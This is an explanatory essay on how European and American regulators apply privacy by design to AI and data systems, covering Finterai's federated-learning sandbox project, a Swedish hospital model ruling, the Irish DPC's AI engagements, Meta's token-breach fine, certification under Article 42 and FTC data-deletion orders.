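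The Norwegian start-up Finterai wanted to solve this with federated learning. Each bank would train detection models on its own records, and the banks would share only the trained models. Finterai would check the models for weaknesses and make sure they contained no personal data. Much of the system would run in the cloud, and each bank would be responsible for securing its own part.

Norway applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. In November 2021 its data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, admitted Finterai to its *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which its staff and a company work through a product's legal problems together. The financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, helped with questions of financial law (Finanstilsynet, 2022). Datatilsynet's *Finterai* summarises the conclusions, which cover responsibility, data minimisation and security.

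The authority concluded that the banks are the controllers because they have a decisive influence on why and how the system processes data. The duty of data protection by design therefore falls on the banks, even though Finterai designed the system. Finterai is probably their processor, but the authority wanted a more detailed assessment before deciding.

Data minimisation proved difficult even without data sharing. A shared model needs the same kinds of input at every bank, but money-laundering law requires banks to collect more data about high-risk customers than about others. If the model required the source of each customer's wealth, a savings bank with mostly low-risk customers might have to start collecting that information just to take part. The bank would then hold more personal data than before, even though no records left it. Datatilsynet did not rule out a common list of data that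 every bank must have, but it wanted the system designed so that banks could wait to obtain personal data until they knew they would use it.

The authority discussed the security risk of *model inversion*, in which someone with a trained model tries to reconstruct its training data. It considered the risk low but "difficult to evaluate". Finterai was more worried. In *Angrepsflater innen AI*, a set of company slides, Skage writes that the sandbox project revealed how hard it is to avoid unintended memorisation, or even to check for it. He considers reconstruction the most dangerous attack, because a fraud detector could reveal a person's full financial information. He also warns about membership inference. In Finterai's case, learning that someone was among the examples of laundering would reveal that a bank had suspected them.

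Skage's defences include collecting less data, preferring small and simple models, and attacking one's own model before others do. He also advises companies to treat models as personal data. This is prudent, but it undermines the reason for the design, since the banks wanted to exchange models because they could not exchange personal data.

Datatilsynet did not certify that the models were anonymous or that the system complied with the GDPR. It states that sandbox conclusions are neither binding decisions nor prior approval, and that participants may ignore the advice. The banks would still have had to carry out their own assessment. They also had few alternatives. Datatilsynet reports from a later project on direct sharing among the savings banks of the Eika alliance that the law gives "some, but limited" scope for such sharing.

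### A stricter answer in Sweden

The Swedish authority, IMY, reached a different conclusion about a similar design in March 2023. Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital wanted to train a model together to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. IMY considered the same kind of attack as Datatilsynet had and found that either party could extract personal data about the other's patients, although this would be cumbersome. Exchanging what the models had learned would therefore count as disclosing personal data. This was a serious obstacle, because patient data in Sweden are generally secret.

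IMY limited its conclusion to this project and said that it might not apply to other forms of federated learning. The number of participants may partly explain this limit. With only two hospitals, anything in the joint model that did not come from one must have come from the other, whereas with ten banks the source would be harder to identify. IMY did not examine data minimisation.

Neither authority's summary gives a measured success rate for the attacks it discusses. Measurement would have helped, but Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a failed attack can mean either that the data are safe or that the attack was too weak. For example, suppose a membership-inference test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and a developer runs it on 1,000 training records. About one false alarm is expected, and four or more would occur by chance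 only about 2% of the time, so the developer treats four flags as a warning. If the model has memorised three people's records and the test catches all three, the total reaches four only if there is also a false alarm, so the model would still pass 37% of the time.

In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB asks controllers to document their tests but does not explain how to design one. Brännvall and colleagues want developers to try each test on cases with known answers and report the smallest leak it can detect, its bias and its uncertainty. Makers of medical diagnostic tests already have to do something similar. However, even a good test usually combines many records, and one person's data may be too little for a reliable measurement.

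An authority also needs staff who can judge such a test. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen, 2023), a review commissioned by Datatilsynet, was positive about the sandbox overall but recommended bringing in more technical expertise, for example in federated learning.

### What happens after a sandbox project

*From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) examines the 16 projects that the Norwegian sandbox ran up to the end of 2024 and draws on interviews with three officials. The officials insisted that the sandbox is "not a compliance check". Participants get no exemption from the law, and the authority can still take action against them.

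In practice, the authority seldom returns to a finished project. In 2023 it had 68 staff and more than 4,200 new cases, and one official thought it was unlikely to take enforcement action later because it lacked resources. The advice therefore works mainly when participants want to follow it, as in a project on Microsoft's Copilot at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Fifteen users tried the assistant, which had access to every internal document and email that they could open themselves. If a student wrote to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds, Copilot would receive the health data. The authority recommended that the university clearly limit the tasks it would use Copilot for, and the university decided against a full roll-out.

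Paul and Åm also found that officials could end up siding with the project. When the authority concluded that Norway's welfare administration lacked a sufficient legal basis for a tool to predict sick leave, it recommended removing the legal obstacles. This is awkward for a body whose job is to enforce the law that created them. Outsiders therefore have reason to give a favourable sandbox report less weight than a decision reached after a complaint.

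### The Irish authority's talks with technology companies

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviews far more products than the Norwegian sandbox and publishes much less about each. It is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how its supervision staff worked with AI companies between 2021 and 2025. The arrangement, which the DPC calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", is voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and meant to influence a product's design before any processing starts.

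In those five years the staff dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, according to the Data Protection Commission (2026). The products and services ranged from language models and agents to face recognition and recommender systems. Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan said in May 2026 that AI accounted for a quarter of the authority's contacts with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter, Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

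Even when engagement is "voluntary", the DPC often makes the first approach. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,222 supervision engagements of all kinds in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies. It puts the share started by the DPC at 57%.

Most of the AI engagements ended in recommendations, and better architecture would have solved few of the problems the DPC found. Transparency was an issue in 72% of the outcomes (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies thought they had good reason to say little, because fraudsters who know how a detector works may be able to evade it. The DPC replied that explaining the processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. Its other main concern was companies' reliance on legitimate interests as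 the legal basis for training.

Data minimisation has its own chapter in the report, and the DPC lists it among the areas where it secured "significant improvements". The DPC's announcement gives no figure for how much less data any product used as a result.

The best-documented example is Meta's plan to train AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, which the company paused in June 2024 after talks with the DPC. The pause delayed the training by almost a year. Euronews (2025) wrote that the DPC "ordered" Meta to halt, but Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* describes an unnamed platform provider voluntarily pausing such a plan after the DPC intervened. A voluntary pause fits better with how the DPC's supervision staff work.

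According to the DPC, Meta simplified its objection form, added measures to remove identifying details, and filtered both the training data and the model's outputs before going ahead in May 2025. The DPC also required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working. LinkedIn had to improve its data minimisation, transparency and protection of under-18s. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that the DPC had not approved the processing or found it compliant in either case.

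OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent changed less before its EU launch in July 2025. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviewed the impact assessment, asked for a technical demonstration and obtained clearer information for users, according to McCann FitzGerald, which mentions no change to what the agent could access. The subject is still open. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) of 4 December, the DPC said it had spent recent weeks in talks with several global technology companies about agents and the related training of models.

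### How much the advice is worth

A recommendation from the DPC's supervision staff does not bind the company, and following it gives the company no immunity. The DPC can still open a formal inquiry. In a cross-border case it must then send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which may object, so the staff cannot promise a favourable result. A court can also disagree with the authorities.

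Companies still have good reasons to heed regulators' advice. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to suspend the processing. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into the training the following year. A company that ignores a specific warning will also find it hard to argue later that it was not negligent. Non-binding advice can also persuade a court. When the Cologne court refused to stop Meta's training, it noted that the DPC, which had not taken action against Meta, shared its assessment.

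### What was wrong with Facebook's tokens

In December 2024 the DPC fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 data breach. The case did not involve AI, but €240 million of the total was for violations of Article 25, so it shows how heavily an authority can fine a company for a design it considers defective.

The fault lay in *tokens*, codes that Facebook used to check who a user was and what they were allowed to see. The Data Protection Commission (2024) explains how three harmless features combined to give them away:

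1. "View As" let a user see their own page as somebody else would see it. Suppose Ana chose to view hers as Ben.
2. A tool for posting birthday greetings was available in that view, and from July 2017 it could call up a new video uploader.
3. The uploader created a token with full permissions, but for Ben instead of Ana.
4. Ana could use the token to open Ben's whole profile, and then repeat the trick from his account to reach other people's.

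Between 14 and 28 September 2018, attackers used scripts to do this to about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in the European Economic Area. Facebook's security staff noticed the attack because video uploads had risen abnormally.

The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* sets out two design failures. The Commission fined Meta €130 million under Article 25(1) because it had not made the processing secure against attack and had not used more suitable measures that were available. It fined Meta €110 million under Article 25(2) because the tokens gave much broader access than their purpose required, and another €11 million for an incomplete breach notification and poor records.

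Designers of AI agents can learn the most from the finding on Article 25(2). A token that could only upload one video would have been of little use to the attackers, even with the other mistakes. An agent that gets access to a user's entire mailbox to find one email has a similar fault, which a company can notice before a breach.

The Italian authority has applied Article 25 to machine-learning systems. It found a breach in the use of face recognition at Milan Linate airport because the airport company controlled the central database of templates. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million for several breaches, including one of Article 25(1). Luka said that it excluded minors, but the service did not check users' ages. Neither ruling shows how large a fine for a badly designed AI system would be under Article 25 alone, because the published Linate ruling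 does not state whether there was a fine, and Luka's fine also covered other breaches.

### How technical measures affect a fine

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two upper limits. For a breach of Article 25 or of the security duty in Article 32, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the principles in Article 5, including data minimisation and purpose limitation, both figures double. A system that collects too much data can breach both sets of rules, in which case the lower limit gives the company little protection. Meta's turnover was about €125 billion in the year before the decision, so the lower limit was €2.5 billion, and its fines under Article 25 came to about a tenth of that.

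Within these limits, the authority has to consider a list of factors in Article 83(2). Architecture bears on several of them.

| Factor | How a design can matter |
|---|---|
| Number of people affected and the damage they suffered | A thief who copies one share of a split iris code gets only random numbers |
| Intent or negligence | A company that knew of a safer design and rejected it without a reason looks negligent |
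| Steps taken to limit the damage | A company that can cancel stolen tokens at once may prevent further misuse |
| Degree of responsibility, given the measures taken under Articles 25 and 32 | The authority compares what the company built with what the law expected of it |
| Kinds of personal data affected | A form that asks for an age band has no exact dates of birth to lose |
| Approved certification | The authority must take it into account, but it need not lower the fine |

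One of the factors authorities must weigh when setting a fine expressly mentions technical measures. In its guidelines on calculating fines, the EDPB explains that good measures will usually count as neutral, because the law already requires them. They reduce a fine only in exceptional cases, when a company has gone beyond its obligations, while poor measures can increase it. Privacy by architecture therefore benefits a company mainly by reducing the number of people harmed and perhaps preventing an infringement altogether.

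In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed millions of people's data. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were appropriate. This is much easier with test results and design records from before the attack. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, decided the same month, the Court held that an authority may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

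Authorities do not fine every breach. In 2024 the DPC reprimanded a short-term rental platform for demanding identity documents from someone who wanted their data erased. The demand breached the data-minimisation duty, but the DPC did not fine the platform, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2024*. The firm concludes that the DPC regards fines as a last resort and is more concerned with bringing companies into compliance.

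### Why a certificate is evidence and not immunity

Certification under Article 42 is the closest thing to official recognition of a design. A company can ask an accredited certification body, or in some countries the authority itself, to assess its processing against published criteria. The assessors get access to the processing, so they can check things that a customer has to take on trust. A national authority must approve the criteria, or the EDPB must do so if the certificate is to be valid throughout the EU. The EDPB approved the first criteria for an EU-wide certificate, Europrivacy, in October 2022.

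Certification would be particularly useful to organisations that buy AI systems, because they seldom know enough to inspect them. After a sandbox project on software that archives correspondence, Datatilsynet reported that such buyers had a considerable need for guidance and tools. If Finterai had a certificate for its part of the processing, a bank could cite it as evidence of having chosen a processor with sufficient guarantees, as Article 28 requires. The bank could also cite a certificate for its own processing as part of its evidence that it complies with Article 25.

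Under the GDPR, certification is only "an element" in demonstrating compliance, and Article 42(4) adds that it does not reduce a company's responsibility or limit the authorities' powers. This is sensible because a certificate is valid for up to three years, while the company may update its software every week and attackers keep finding new methods. If certificates gave immunity, a company could keep using a design after its weakness became public, and the authority could do nothing until the certificate expired or was withdrawn.

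A certificate also proves only what its criteria test. If the criteria require only a procedure for checking whether a model leaks, a company may pass with a written procedure and a record of failed attacks. A bank would learn much more from a certificate that required a test able to detect a leak affecting three people in 1,000. The validated tests that Brännvall and colleagues propose could supply criteria like this.

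### American orders to delete data and models

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 25. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and it usually imposes detailed duties only on companies it has already accused of breaking the law. After a breach exposed the data of about 2.5 million customers of the alcohol-delivery service Drizly, the FTC ordered the company in 2023 to destroy data it did not need and publish a schedule stating why it kept the rest and for how long. Such orders commonly last 20 years, and each violation can cost a company more than $50,000. They are more specific than the GDPR's duty of data minimisation and easier to enforce, but they bind only the companies named in them. In 2021 the FTC also made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users'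 pictures, as well as pictures it had promised to remove. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, European authorities may also order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model if a milder measure would not be enough.
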